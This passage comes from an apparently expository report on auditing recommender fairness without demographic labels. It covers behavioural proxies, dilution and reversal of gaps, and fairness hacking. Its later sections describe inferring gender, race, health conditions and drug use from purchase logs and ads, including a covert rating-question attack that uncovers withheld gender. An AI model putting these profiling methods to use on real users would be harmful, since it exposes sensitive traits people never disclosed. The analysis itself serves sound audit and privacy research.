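The published percentages are whole numbers, so these results could be off by a point or two, but the match for gender is weak even allowing for that. If an auditor used the least active bucket as a stand-in for women, about seven in ten people in it would be men, and 84% of the women would be in other buckets. Usage is more closely related to age. Users aged 34 or over are three times as common in the lowest bucket as in the highest, but nearly three-quarters of the lowest bucket are under 34.

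The formula also works for people who left the gender field blank. They are 9% of all users, but about 13% of the lowest bucket and 7% of the highest. An audit restricted to users who stated their gender would therefore exclude a larger share of inactive users than of active ones.

As on Last.fm, men on MovieLens are more active than women on average. In *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 139 ratings per man and 115 per woman in training data covering 4,331 men and 1,709 women. The gap is much wider among the most active users. When they split each gender into 20 equal groups by number of ratings, the most active group of men averaged about 700 ratings and the most active group of women about 400. The most active 5% of all MovieLens users would therefore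 probably include fewer women than the overall averages suggest.

Mansoury and colleagues also found that activity didn't explain the whole gender gap in recommendation quality. With one of their four algorithms, which recommends what similar users liked, women got less accurate recommendations than men who had rated the same number of films. Grouping users by activity would hide this difference, because these women and men would be in the same group.

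Heavy use thus leans female on Amazon and male on Last.fm and MovieLens. The age pattern also reverses, at least between Amazon and Last.fm. Adults under 35 buy on fewer days than middle-aged customers on Amazon, while Last.fm's heaviest listeners are disproportionately in their late teens and early twenties. If the shop relied on the Last.fm result and assumed that its inactive customers were more likely to be women, it would probably be wrong. Auditors probably cannot predict which way these patterns will run on a new service without collecting at least some labels.

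Both datasets have gaps. Neophytou and colleagues removed Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of the total, so the least active listeners are missing, and 20% of users gave no age. The MovieLens users all joined in 2000 and had rated at least 20 films. Neophytou and colleagues add that poor recommendations may drive people away, so low usage among women or older people could partly result from bad service.

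### Spending and price as signs of income

Income is the attribute people are most tempted to infer from a behaviour log, because the log can record spending directly. The clearest test of spending as a proxy for income comes from Togo, where the government wanted to send pandemic relief to the poorest mobile phone subscribers but had no income records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimated what each subscriber spent on calls and texts and compared this with surveys of poverty.

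The budget could cover 29% of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers simulated paying the 29% who spent least on their phones. In a survey of 8,915 subscribers in the country's 100 poorest districts, only 32% of those selected were among the poorest 29%, compared with the 29% expected from random selection. In a national survey of 4,171 households, 40% of those selected were among the poorest 29%. The AUC was 0.57 in the poorest districts and 0.63 nationally.

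The same phone records identified the poorest people more accurately when a model used more than total spending. Aiken and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of features, such as where people called from, how much they phoned at night and how they used mobile payments. Of the people it picked, 47% in the poor districts and 50% in the national survey were among the poorest.

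Togo is a demanding test because more than half the population lives below the poverty line. The task was to tell very poor people from poor ones, which may be harder than telling rich shoppers from poor ones. In the poor districts, poverty was itself estimated from household possessions and similar facts, which would weaken any correlation. Phone spending also may not track poverty in the same way as shopping does. Even so, selecting "low spenders" from the log identified the poor hardly more accurately than selecting people at random, although the label suggests poverty.

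Sangani (2022), in *Markups Across the Income Distribution*, compared the price of each item with its wholesale cost in 26 million purchases by American households in 2007. High-income households paid markups 14 percentage points higher on average, but income and other household characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in markups on individual purchases. This suggests that the ranking by highest price paid is a weak guide to income, because it depends on a single purchase. An average over many purchases should do better, because the quirks of individual purchases partly cancel out.

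Cheap purchases may be a particularly unreliable sign of low income. He and Tsvetkova (2025), in *High Socioeconomic Status is Associated with Diverse Consumption across Brands*, used phone location data from October 2019 to trace visits from 13,653 small neighbourhoods to the shops and restaurants of 924 brands in New York State. They took each brand's price level from the review site Yelp, where available, and each neighbourhood's median income from the census. More expensive brands drew visitors from richer neighbourhoods on average, but visitors' neighbourhood income varied widely between brands at the same price level. Lidl, a cheap supermarket, drew people from relatively rich areas, and the luxury brand Gucci drew people from relatively poor ones.

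People from richer neighbourhoods also spread their visits more evenly across price levels. The correlation between a neighbourhood's median income and this spread was 0.36 across the state, 0.20 within New York City and 0.53 outside it. He and Tsvetkova conclude that "cheap goods are for the poor and all goods are for the rich". The Taiwanese wine buyers in the previous section fit this pattern, since some who liked the most expensive bottles also seemed to like the cheapest. A more recent sign is the Nielsen data in BeverageDaily's *A tale of two shoppers* (2026), which show that shops' own-label products appeal to households across income brackets.

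If He and Tsvetkova are right, a group of customers who buy only cheap things will contain many poor people, but a group who buy some cheap things could contain almost anyone. Their evidence is indirect. Each neighbourhood has 600 to 3,000 residents, so a wide spread of visits could come from individuals who shop at every price level or from a mixture of people who each stick to one. The data also record visits rather than purchases, and many people who visit a Gucci shop presumably buy nothing.

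Price level also varies with gender, which makes it a less reliable sign of income. In *The Pink Tax*, Barnes and Brounstein (2026) used American purchase records from 2004 to 2019, keeping only people who lived alone so that they knew who each purchase was for. Women spent about 6.7% more a year than men on packaged goods and paid 5.1% more per unit for products of the same type in the same area. Most of this difference arises because women buy more expensive versions of goods that both genders buy, and little of it comes from razors and other products aimed at one gender. Barnes and Brounstein attribute the higher prices to higher production costs and quality rather than to bigger markups.

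Even if the shop adjusted its price ranking for product category, women would probably still be over-represented among customers who choose the more expensive version of a product. Because women earn less than men on average, using this ranking as a proxy for income would place some women too high.

### Browsing clusters, race and income

Clustering might match demographic groups better than ranking people by one number, because it uses the whole pattern of someone's behaviour. One of the few direct checks comes from research on privacy. In 2020 Google proposed a system called FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts), which would have shown advertisers a person's cohort, a cluster of people with similar browsing habits, instead of that person's browsing history. Critics feared that a cohort might reveal its members' race or income, which would have been useful to an auditor without demographic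 labels. Google tested the system in 2021 and cancelled it at the start of 2022.

Under FLoC, a browser uses a method called SimHash to turn the set of websites its user visited over the past seven days into a string of bits. Similar sets tend to get the same string. A central server sorts the strings and divides them into cohorts with at least k members. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, rebuilt this procedure and ran it on 2017 browsing records from about 94,000 computers whose owners had reported their household's race and income to the research company comScore.

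They first checked whether browsing differed between groups by comparing how often each race and income group visited the most popular websites, starting with the top ten and extending to the top hundred. Every group differed significantly from the population as a whole, while a randomly drawn group did not.

Berke and Calacci then drew ten panels of computers for each week of the year, 520 in total, each matching the American population by race and income. A typical panel had about 22,000 computers. They sorted each panel into cohorts of at least 30 and applied a test called t-closeness, which Google had used to find cohorts that visited sensitive websites unusually often. A cohort fails if any group's share of the cohort exceeds its share of the panel by more than a threshold t. Black users were 13% of a panel, so at t = 0.1 a cohort failed if more than 23% of its members were Black.

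Some small cohorts will fail by chance. In a random group of 30 people, seven or more would be Black about 9% of the time. Berke and Calacci therefore compared the number of failures with the number expected if cohorts were unrelated to race and income. They found no detectable difference for either race or income, and changing the minimum cohort size did not alter this result. Although racial and income groups browsed differently, a person's cohort revealed no more about their race or income than chance would.

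Berke and Calacci call this surprising and do not settle on an explanation. The differences in browsing may be too small to shape the cohorts, or the cohorts may reflect interests shared across racial and income groups. FLoC may also cluster poorly, in which case a better algorithm could produce a different result. Google's own trial used cohorts of at least 2,000 people drawn from a far larger population. The comScore participants had joined for cash prizes and free software, and the labels describe households, so a computer's main user might not match its label. A news site that audits its recommender across communities of readers has no grounds to assume that those communities are related to race, but evidence from one abandoned system isn't enough to conclude that they are unrelated.

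Records of where people go can carry information about income. He and Tsvetkova trained a simple regression to predict a neighbourhood's median income from the brands its residents visited. For neighbourhoods outside its training data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the true figures. Averaging over many residents made this much easier than predicting one person's income would be. Like the model in Togo, but unlike FLoC, the regression was trained on true labels, so it could give weight to the behaviour that goes with income and ignore the rest.

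## What a gap between behavioural groups can and cannot show

Suppose the online shop splits its customers by spending and finds that low spenders get worse recommendations. A manager who believes that low spenders are more often women may conclude that the recommender serves women badly. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Low spenders get worse recommendations than high spenders.
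2. Women make up a larger share of the low spenders than of the high spenders.
3. The difference in quality between the spending groups carries over to women and men.
4. Therefore, women get worse recommendations than men.

The shop can check the premise about spending in its own log. To check women's share of each group, it needs gender labels for at least a sample of customers. The hardest premise to check is that the difference between spending groups carries over to women and men, because that depends on how well the recommender serves women and men within each group. If the shop knew that, it could compare women with men directly instead of relying on this argument.

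### Heavy users sometimes get worse recommendations

In the three Amazon categories that Li and colleagues tested, the top 5% of users by spending scored 12 to 22 points higher on F1@10 than everyone else, depending on the recommender. Unequal maximum scores explain part of this gap, but the top spenders scored higher every time.

In *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, Ji and Zhang (2022) found mostly the opposite when they compared the more active half of users with the less active half. They hid each user's last interaction, so that everyone had the same maximum score, and tested how often five recommenders found it. On film ratings, Yelp reviews and Amazon music, all five found it more often for the less active half. On Amazon electronics, three did, and the two exceptions take the order of a user's purchases into account.

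The researchers suspect that old interactions mislead a recommender about what someone wants now. A customer with ten years of purchases, for example, may have given the system plenty of data about tastes they no longer have. Users who had interacted with the service shortly before the test got better recommendations from all five systems, which fits this suspicion.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say what reversed the result. Li and colleagues looked at the top 5% of users and had the recommender pick hidden purchases from a list that included 100 random items, whereas Ji and Zhang looked at the top half and used the whole catalogue. Han and colleagues also hid one item per user but found that active users did somewhat better, so equal maximum scores can't be the full explanation. The shop should measure the gap on its own log before anyone interprets it.

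Women's share of the low spenders is just as uncertain, since women tend to be the heavier users on Amazon and men on Last.fm. If the shop's customers resemble Amazon's, women will probably be over-represented among the high spenders, and the manager's argument would imply that men get worse service.

### Mixed groups dilute a gap

Even if both of these premises hold, the size of a gap between behavioural groups says little about the size of a gap between women and men. Take the simplest case, in which quality depends only on gender. Women score W on average and men score M, whatever they spend. If women make up a share p of a group, the group's average is

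pW + (1 − p)M = M − p(M − W)

Subtracting the low spenders' average from the high spenders' average leaves

gap between spending groups = (p_low − p_high) × (M − W)

So the gap between behavioural groups equals the true gap multiplied by the difference in the groups' composition. Women make up about 31% of the least active Last.fm users and about 20% of the most active. A true 10-point gap between men and women would therefore appear as a gap of 0.11 × 10, or 1.1 points, between the activity groups.

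An auditor can also use the rule to check whether gender could explain an observed gap. If the shop found a 20-point gap between groups with this composition, gender alone could explain it only if men scored about 180 points higher than women, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Most of the gap would have to come from something else that differs between the groups, such as the amount of data the recommender has about each customer.

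Suppose instead that quality depends only on behaviour, which is the manager's best case. The gap between men and women then equals the gap between the behavioural groups multiplied by the difference between the share of men who are in the better-served group and the share of women who are. The most active bucket on Last.fm held 16% of the men and 11% of the women. If users in that bucket scored 10 points higher than everyone else, men would score only half a point higher than women on average. The manager would be right that women get worse recommendations, but the 10-point gap would greatly overstate the difference.

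### A case where the argument points the wrong way

Quality usually depends on both gender and behaviour, and then a behavioural gap can point to the wrong group. Imagine 500 women and 500 men with these average scores:

| | Women | Men | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 0.30 (400 women) | 0.50 (100 men) | 0.34 |
| Inactive users | 0.20 (100 women) | 0.35 (400 men) | 0.32 |
| All users | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

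An auditor who sees only the activity groups learns that inactive users get slightly worse recommendations. Men get better recommendations than women among active users, among inactive users and overall, but an auditor who also knows that 80% of the inactive users are men could wrongly infer that men are worse off.

The active group has the higher average because activity raises everyone's score. This slightly outweighs the effect of its members being mostly women, whom the recommender serves badly. Women's greater activity also hides part of their disadvantage. If only 100 of the 500 women were active, as with the men, women would average 0.22, and the gap between women and men would be 16 points instead of 10.

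An auditor can't rule out this kind of case by analysing the group averages more closely. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the auditor knows each group's size, number of women and average score (0.34 and 0.32). These facts are compatible with men scoring 0.38 higher than women on average, but also with women scoring 0.42 higher than men.

The elements of the example are realistic. Mansoury and colleagues found that one algorithm gave women less accurate film recommendations than it gave men who had rated the same number of films. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, found a reversal in a working recommender, though they compared item suppliers rather than users. When they pooled all users, relevant items from one group of suppliers got less exposure than those from the other. After they reweighted the data so that both groups' items had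 similar users, the first group's items got more exposure.

Prost and colleagues explain how pooled figures can mislead, using the example of a social media site that ranks items less well for casual users than for frequent ones. A group of suppliers whose items appeal mainly to casual users will look badly treated in the pooled figures, even if the system ranks its items higher than the other group's for every user. They liken this to graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had the higher overall admission rate because they applied to departments that admitted a larger share of applicants, although women had a slight advantage within departments.

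Reweighting would not solve the shop's problem, because Prost and colleagues knew which group each supplier belonged to, and the shop does not know this about its users. Adjusting for activity can also hide a real problem. If women use the shop less because its recommendations have been poor, comparing women and men with equal activity leaves out some of the harm the auditor set out to measure.

### What closing the activity gap would do for women

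If the shop in the example raised every inactive user's score by 0.02, both activity groups would average 0.34, and UGF, the gap between them, would be zero. But four in five inactive users are men, so the men's average would rise by 0.016 and the women's by only 0.004. The gap between men and women would widen from 10 points to 11.2. Lowering every active user's score by 0.02 instead would widen the gap between men and women by the same amount and make nobody better off.

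The shop could also close the activity gap by giving the whole improvement to inactive women, which would raise their average from 0.20 to 0.30 and reduce the gap between men and women to 8 points. UGF is zero in all three cases, so an optimiser without gender data has no basis for selecting the one that helps women.

Closing the gap between active and inactive users does little to narrow the gap between men and women, even when a larger share of women are inactive. On Last.fm, the least active bucket held 16% of the women and 13% of the men. Raising everyone in that bucket by 1.1 points would narrow the gap between men and women by about 0.03 points, so if the true gap were 10 points, almost all of it would remain. Better service for inactive users may well be worthwhile, but the shop shouldn't present it as a remedy for discrimination against women.

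### No gap does not mean no discrimination

The reverse argument, which a company might prefer, is at least as weak. Equally good recommendations for high and low spenders don't rule out discrimination against women. If inactive men in the example scored 0.375 instead of 0.35, both activity groups would average exactly 0.34, while men would average 0.40 and women 0.28.

Dilution also makes a real gap hard to tell from chance. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found that NDCG@10, a measure of recommendation quality, had a standard deviation of 33 points across users for one recommender on MovieLens. With that much variation, an auditor who knew users' genders would need about 90 women and 90 men for a 10-point gap to reach twice its standard error. An auditor who saw only the diluted gap of 1.1 points would need about 7,200 users in each activity group. An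 auditor with a small dataset could therefore easily find no significant gap between spending groups even if the recommender served women much worse.

The absence of a gap between two behavioural groups is informative only when nearly all the members of one are women and nearly all the members of the other are men. Mixing within the groups would then dilute a gap between women and men only a little, and would leave little room for reversing it. Few of the behavioural groups that researchers have checked come close to this split.

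### The case for behavioural groups in their own right

Behavioural audits are still useful. Li and colleagues describe the gap between active and inactive users as unfair without saying that inactive users belong to any demographic group. They object that the system favours the users who supply the most data and leaves most users with worse service. A customer who can afford to shop only twice a year can reasonably complain if the shop neglects them, whatever their gender.

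A shop can't know a new customer's taste as well as a regular's, so part of the gap between them may be unavoidable, and that part doesn't seem to wrong the new customer. But on film ratings, Han and colleagues' method helped less active users without making results worse for active ones. If a shop could make that improvement and didn't, new customers have a much stronger complaint. It therefore helps to ask how much of the gap a better method would remove, as well as how big the gap is.

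Demographic categories can also miss poor service. Rampisela and colleagues divided MovieLens users into 12 groups by combinations of gender, age and occupation. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For the recommender with the best scores, the coefficient was 0.13 between the groups' averages but 0.71 between individuals. Almost all of the inequality was within groups, where a demographic audit would not find it.

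The individual figure exaggerates the problem. About 62% of users scored zero because none of their hidden films appeared in their top ten, and many of them might have scored well if the researchers had hidden different films. Averaging over a group removes much of this luck. Some of the variation within groups is probably real, though, and behavioural groups, such as the reader communities of Steindl and colleagues, are one way to find it.

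The best grouping also depends on what the audit is for. Wang and colleagues give the example of software that detects toxic comments, where the writer's dialect may affect performance more than any standard demographic category does. They add that a legal audit could still require protected attributes.

A behavioural gap can also be a reason to look more closely. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. They examined whether a measure that needs no labels rises and falls with demographic disparities, using 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 American users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day, they added up the likes and retweets each user received and calculated two measures of inequality, the Gini coefficient and the share that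 went to the top 1% of users. They also calculated how far the average for each gender, race, age or political group was from the overall average.

In principle, the gap between groups and the inequality among individuals can change independently. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with six people in two groups. Swapping the holdings of one person in each group removes the gap between the groups but leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25. Moving some holdings from richer to poorer people within each group lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.21 but leaves the gap unchanged.

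On Twitter, inequality and the average demographic disparity were mostly correlated, with correlations as high as 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for combinations such as age and gender. Ghosh and colleagues found a weaker correlation when they compared only the best-off and worst-off groups, and one of the correlations for political views alone was not statistically significant. They recommend inequality measures as a potentially useful proxy for average disparities.

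The strongest correlations may partly result from how the average disparity is calculated. It counts likes and retweets without dividing by the day's total, so a single viral tweet will tend to raise both it and the Gini coefficient that day. The comparison of best-off and worst-off groups uses a ratio, which depends less on the day's total, and its correlations were weaker. A correlation over time also doesn't show how large the disparity is on any given day or which group is worse off. These results are decent support for using a rise in inequality as a warning sign, but not for using it to measure discrimination.

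The name of a finding should match what the auditor measured. If the shop compares customers by spending, it has found a gap between high and low spenders. If it calls this a "gender gap" or "bias against the poor", it claims something it hasn't measured. Even "disadvantaged users" is a risky label for low spenders, since readers may take it to mean poor people. If the shop suspects that the gap affects women, it can state this as a hypothesis and collect some gender labels to test it.

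### Choosing groups to get the preferred result

A behaviour log gives an auditor hundreds of ways to divide users into groups, far more than when comparing women with men. Three ways of ranking users, four cutoffs and two quality scores already give 24 versions of the same audit. For the same grocery recommendations, Li and colleagues found a gap more than twice as large when users were grouped by number of interactions as when they were grouped by highest price paid. They published both figures, but a company that wanted to look fair, or a critic, could publish only the one that supported their case.

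The choice of groups can even determine whether there is anything to fix. Rahmani and Dehghan tested a recommender called PF on Last.fm. Its NDCG@10 was lower for the most active 5% of users than for the rest (2.59 against 3.78), but higher for the 20% with the most popular items in their records (4.85 against 3.44). Fairness re-ranking left PF's results unchanged when users were grouped by activity, but cut the gap by 97% when they were grouped by popularity. The Last.fm activity group may have contained the wrong users, but an outsider who saw only a report of no disadvantage for inactive users could not have known that.

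Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two ways to deliberately manipulate a fairness assessment. "Intra-metric fairness hacking" means adding or removing attributes until a fairness measure gives the desired answer, and "inter-metric fairness hacking" means switching measures until one does. They gave 100 imaginary people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and simulated an algorithm with no bias towards any of them. By chance, some attributes still showed large gaps and others showed none, so someone could have picked attributes to argue that the algorithm was biased or that it was fair. With 1,000 attributes, about 50 should show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level by chance.

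A standard protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicts how much medical care people use, based on an American survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. These are the gaps by race, in percentage points:

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
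| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts high use of care for each group, and equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose use was high. All three gaps are statistically significant before the correction, but only the gap in statistical parity is still significant afterwards.

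The correction protects against false alarms, but a company could abuse it. A shop that wanted to report no significant gap by spending could also test 133 groupings that nobody had asked about, such as whether customers buy on Tuesdays, and then correct for all the tests. The auditor should therefore correct only for groupings that someone had a reason to test, and should list those groupings before seeing any scores.

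Meding and Hagendorff show that such manipulation is possible, but they don't document a company doing it on purpose. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims could be true, and were, because overall reoffending rates differed between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff say they can't assert that either side chose its measure to mislead.

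Researchers can also miss a pattern because of how they draw their groups. Neophytou and colleagues redrew the age bands of an earlier study and found a trend with age that its researchers had missed. Trying different groupings is therefore worthwhile, as long as the auditor labels the results as exploratory.

For the main result, Meding and Hagendorff recommend preregistration, publicly recording the groups and measures before the analysis. The shop could register its spending ranking, its cutoffs and its use of NDCG@10, then publish every result with an uncertainty interval. Outsiders can't rerun the audit without the log, but they could check that the shop reported the comparisons it registered.

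## Predicting protected attributes from logs

The online shop can check whether its recommendations serve women worse than men by training a model to predict each customer's gender and then comparing the predicted groups. Purchase frequency predicted gender poorly in the earlier regression, but what customers buy is a much better predictor. A model can rank customers well by how likely they are to belong to a small group and still be wrong about most of the customers it assigns to that group.

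### How a model learns from labelled customers

The shop first needs some customers whose gender it knows, perhaps from a survey. It turns each customer's history into a row of numbers, known as features. In a simple version, each number is 1 if the customer has ever bought from a particular product category and 0 if not. If the first three categories are lipstick, batteries and fishing tackle, a customer who has bought from the first two but not the third has a row that starts 1, 1, 0.

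The shop then fits a model to most of the labelled customers and keeps the rest aside as a test. Logistic regression is one of the simplest models:

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the features. Training chooses the constant b and the weights w so that the probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible. A category's odds ratio is e^w. If lipstick has an odds ratio of 3, buying it triples the odds that a customer is a woman, other purchases being equal. A customer who would otherwise have a 50% probability of being a woman (odds of 1 to 1) would then have a 75% probability (odds of 3 to 1).

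Finally, the shop runs the model on everyone whose gender it doesn't know. It can keep the resulting probabilities or use a cut-off to turn them into labels.

### Likes, film ratings and shopping baskets

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel drew wide attention to this method in 2013 by applying it to the Likes of 58,000 Facebook users. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they compressed a table of 1s and 0s covering about 55,000 Likes into 100 numbers per person that captured the main patterns, then predicted personal characteristics from those numbers. Their models reached an AUC of 0.93 for gender and 0.73 for smoking.

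Income was harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income and accounted for up to about 18% of the variation.

Other researchers worked with shopping baskets and loyalty-card records, mostly to help businesses with their marketing. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work that predicted gender from film ratings with about 80% accuracy. If the raters resembled those in MovieLens 1M, 72% of whom are men, that is only about 8 percentage points better than always guessing "man".

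Bhagat and colleagues then designed a recommender that picks its questions in order to find out something the user has withheld. It assumes that user i, who belongs to type t (here, women or men), rates film j as follows:

rating = u_i · v_j + z_jt + noise

The first term measures how well the user's tastes match the film, and z_jt is the extra amount that people of type t give it. If women rate a film much higher than men with the same tastes do, a rating of that film reveals a lot about the user's gender. One version of the system asks about the films with the largest difference in z first. Another chooses each question based on the answers so far, to minimise the expected risk of guessing wrong.

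Bhagat and colleagues describe a privacy attack that infers a user's gender by asking them to rate a few selected films. To the user, this looks like an ordinary request for ratings. With ten questions, the method was 3–20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset, and the recommendations were no worse. An auditor who can put ten questions to a customer could openly ask for their gender instead.

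### What Amazon purchases reveal

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* is the closest test to the shop's problem. The researchers kept 4,248 users who had bought at least 50 different products, and 1,619 product categories that at least 50 users had bought from. For each user, they recorded whether the user had bought from each category, but not how often. For each attribute, they trained a separate model on 80% of the users and tested it on the other 20%.

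The model was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. This version treats two users as similar if there are few categories that only one of them has bought from, which allows the boundary to be curved. The right-hand column of the table covers only test users who lived alone and did not share their account.

| Attribute | Users reporting it | AUC, all users | AUC, lives alone, unshared account |
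|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2,301 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Man | 1,847 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Aged 18–34 | 2,084 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Aged 35–54 | 1,694 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Aged 55 or over | 470 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| White | 3,555 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Black | 354 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Asian | 376 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes | 516 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Smokes cigarettes | 600 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Uses marijuana | 892 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
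| Drinks alcohol | 1,874 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Gender was the easiest attribute to predict. The researchers helped the model by adding "men" or "women" to a product's category whenever the word appeared in its title, so men's and women's vitamins counted as separate categories. This is reasonable because Amazon has its own product titles, but a grocer or a news site would have fewer such clues.

The differences in AUC between the racial groups are too small to interpret. The test set contained only about 70 Black users, so the AUC for that group is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction.

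The researchers also fitted logistic regressions to see which purchases mattered. Containers for used needles had an odds ratio above 7 for diabetes, and rolling paper had one above 30 for marijuana. The AUCs for both attributes are still low, because such a purchase only helps identify the people who make it, and presumably most people with diabetes don't buy needle containers on Amazon. Gender, by contrast, is associated with many purchases, each a weaker predictor.

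Some clues identify only part of a group. Wigs were a strong sign that a customer was Black, but mainly a sign of Black women. A shop that relied on them would probably miss more Black men than Black women, so women would be overrepresented in the group it labelled "Black customers".

The researchers also tested how much data the models needed. With a random 15% of the categories, the AUC for gender was already above 0.8, and adding more categories made less and less difference. For race, diabetes and being 55 or over, the AUC was still rising when all the categories were included.

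### Shared accounts

Only 898 of the 4,248 users, about one in five, lived alone and had an account to themselves. The other accounts may contain purchases made by or for several people. If a woman answers the survey and her husband buys his shaving foam through her account, the model learns what women buy from both spouses' purchases.

Another problem was that the health questions asked whether a condition applied to the respondent or to anyone who lived with them or shared their account. A healthy woman whose flatmate has diabetes therefore counts as a "yes", even if the flatmate buys everything elsewhere. If the model predicts "no" because her purchases show no sign of diabetes, that counts as an error.

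When the researchers included only people who did not share an account, the AUC for diabetes rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and both gender AUCs passed 0.96. The AUCs for race fell slightly. Shared accounts could explain this pattern, because couples usually differ in gender, while people who live together are often of the same race.

The diabetes result is uncertain. Only 61 of the 898 people reported diabetes, so the test set contained about a dozen of them. A standard formula gives an uncertainty range of roughly 0.67 to 0.97. For this comparison, the researchers also tested the existing model, which had been trained on everybody, on a cleaner set of people instead of training a new one.

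Shared accounts are a problem for an audit even if the model is perfect. If a man and a woman use the same account, it has no single correct gender label, and both see the same recommendations. The shop could ask about sharing when it collects labels and report results for unshared accounts separately. But people who live alone differ from other customers, so those results wouldn't apply to everyone.

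### How a good AUC can produce poor labels

An AUC of 0.81 for predicting that someone is Black sounds useful. To see what it might mean for an audit, suppose a classifier finds 70% of the Black users and wrongly flags 25% of everyone else. These error rates are an illustration and don't come from the Amazon study, but they are typical of an AUC of about 0.8. In that study, 354 of the 4,248 users, or 8.3%, were Black:

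| | Black | Not Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as Black | 248 | 974 | 1,222 |
| Not flagged | 106 | 2,920 | 3,026 |
| Total | 354 | 3,894 | 4,248 |

Only 248 of the 1,222 flagged users are Black, about one in five. If the shop compared recommendations for "Black customers" with those for everyone else, four-fifths of its first group would be people who aren't Black. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for women's share of a usage bucket:

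precision = (s × f) / (s × f + (1 − s) × e)

where s is the group's share of all users, f is the fraction of the group that the classifier finds, and e is the fraction of everyone else that it wrongly flags. AUC depends on f and e at every cut-off but ignores s. When s is small, even a modest error rate among everyone else produces more false members than true ones.

A stricter cut-off has limited benefit. If the model's scores follow bell curves in both groups, a cut-off that wrongly flags only 5% of other users as Black would find about a third of the Black users, and the audit would leave out the rest. Precision would rise to 37%, so most of the flagged users would still not be Black.

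Gender is much easier to predict because the groups are similar in size. With an AUC of 0.91 and the same bell-curve assumption, a balanced cut-off would correctly classify about 83% of both women and men. Since women are 55% of the users, about 86% of those labelled "woman" would be women.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. The illustrative race classifier labels 75% of users correctly, but labelling everybody "not Black" would be correct for 92% of them, though useless for an audit. A reported accuracy therefore means little without the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

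Keeping the probabilities instead of applying a cut-off avoids some of these errors, but only if the probabilities are right. The Amazon models gave each user in a small group extra weight during training, so that the two groups counted equally. This common method stops a model from ignoring a small group, but it also makes the model behave as if half of all users were Black. If such a model gives someone an 80% chance of being Black, that means odds of 4 to 1 in an evenly split population. The real odds before looking at any purchases are 354 to 3,894, or about 0.09 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.36 to 1, a probability of about 27%. The shop should therefore check its probabilities against known labels. Among customers given a 30% chance, about 30% should belong to the group.

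### Language models that read ads and chats

A language model can guess users' attributes from general knowledge, without training on labelled users. This makes prediction much easier for an auditor who has no labels, but it also makes it easy to skip checking the guesses.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested this on 435,314 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each ad, summarised what the ads in each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. The researchers compared its accuracy with two kinds of guess based on national statistics:

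| Attribute | Always the most common answer nationally | Random guess in national proportions | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 50% | 75% |
| Age (seven bands) | 21% | 15% | 41% |
| Education | 22% | 27% | 45% |
| Employment | 57% | 47% | 62% |
| Party preference | 3% | 20% | 40% |
| Income (twelve bands) | 9% | 8% | 9% |

Some of these comparisons overstate the model's improvement over guessing, because the volunteers weren't typical Australians. Always guessing the more common gender nationally was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other one would have been right for 64%. The model's 75% is 11 percentage points better than that, rather than 39. The 3% for party preference is an extreme case of the same problem.

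The model picked the right income band no more often than the guesses did, though it was off by fewer bands on average. More capable models may not predict income well either. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 got gender right in 76%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human annotators, but it got income right in only 11%, compared with 9% for the annotators.

Ad logs are also unusual because Facebook chooses ads partly by predicting who will respond, so the language model's input partly reflected Facebook's own profiling. A shop's record of clicks doesn't include the results of such profiling.

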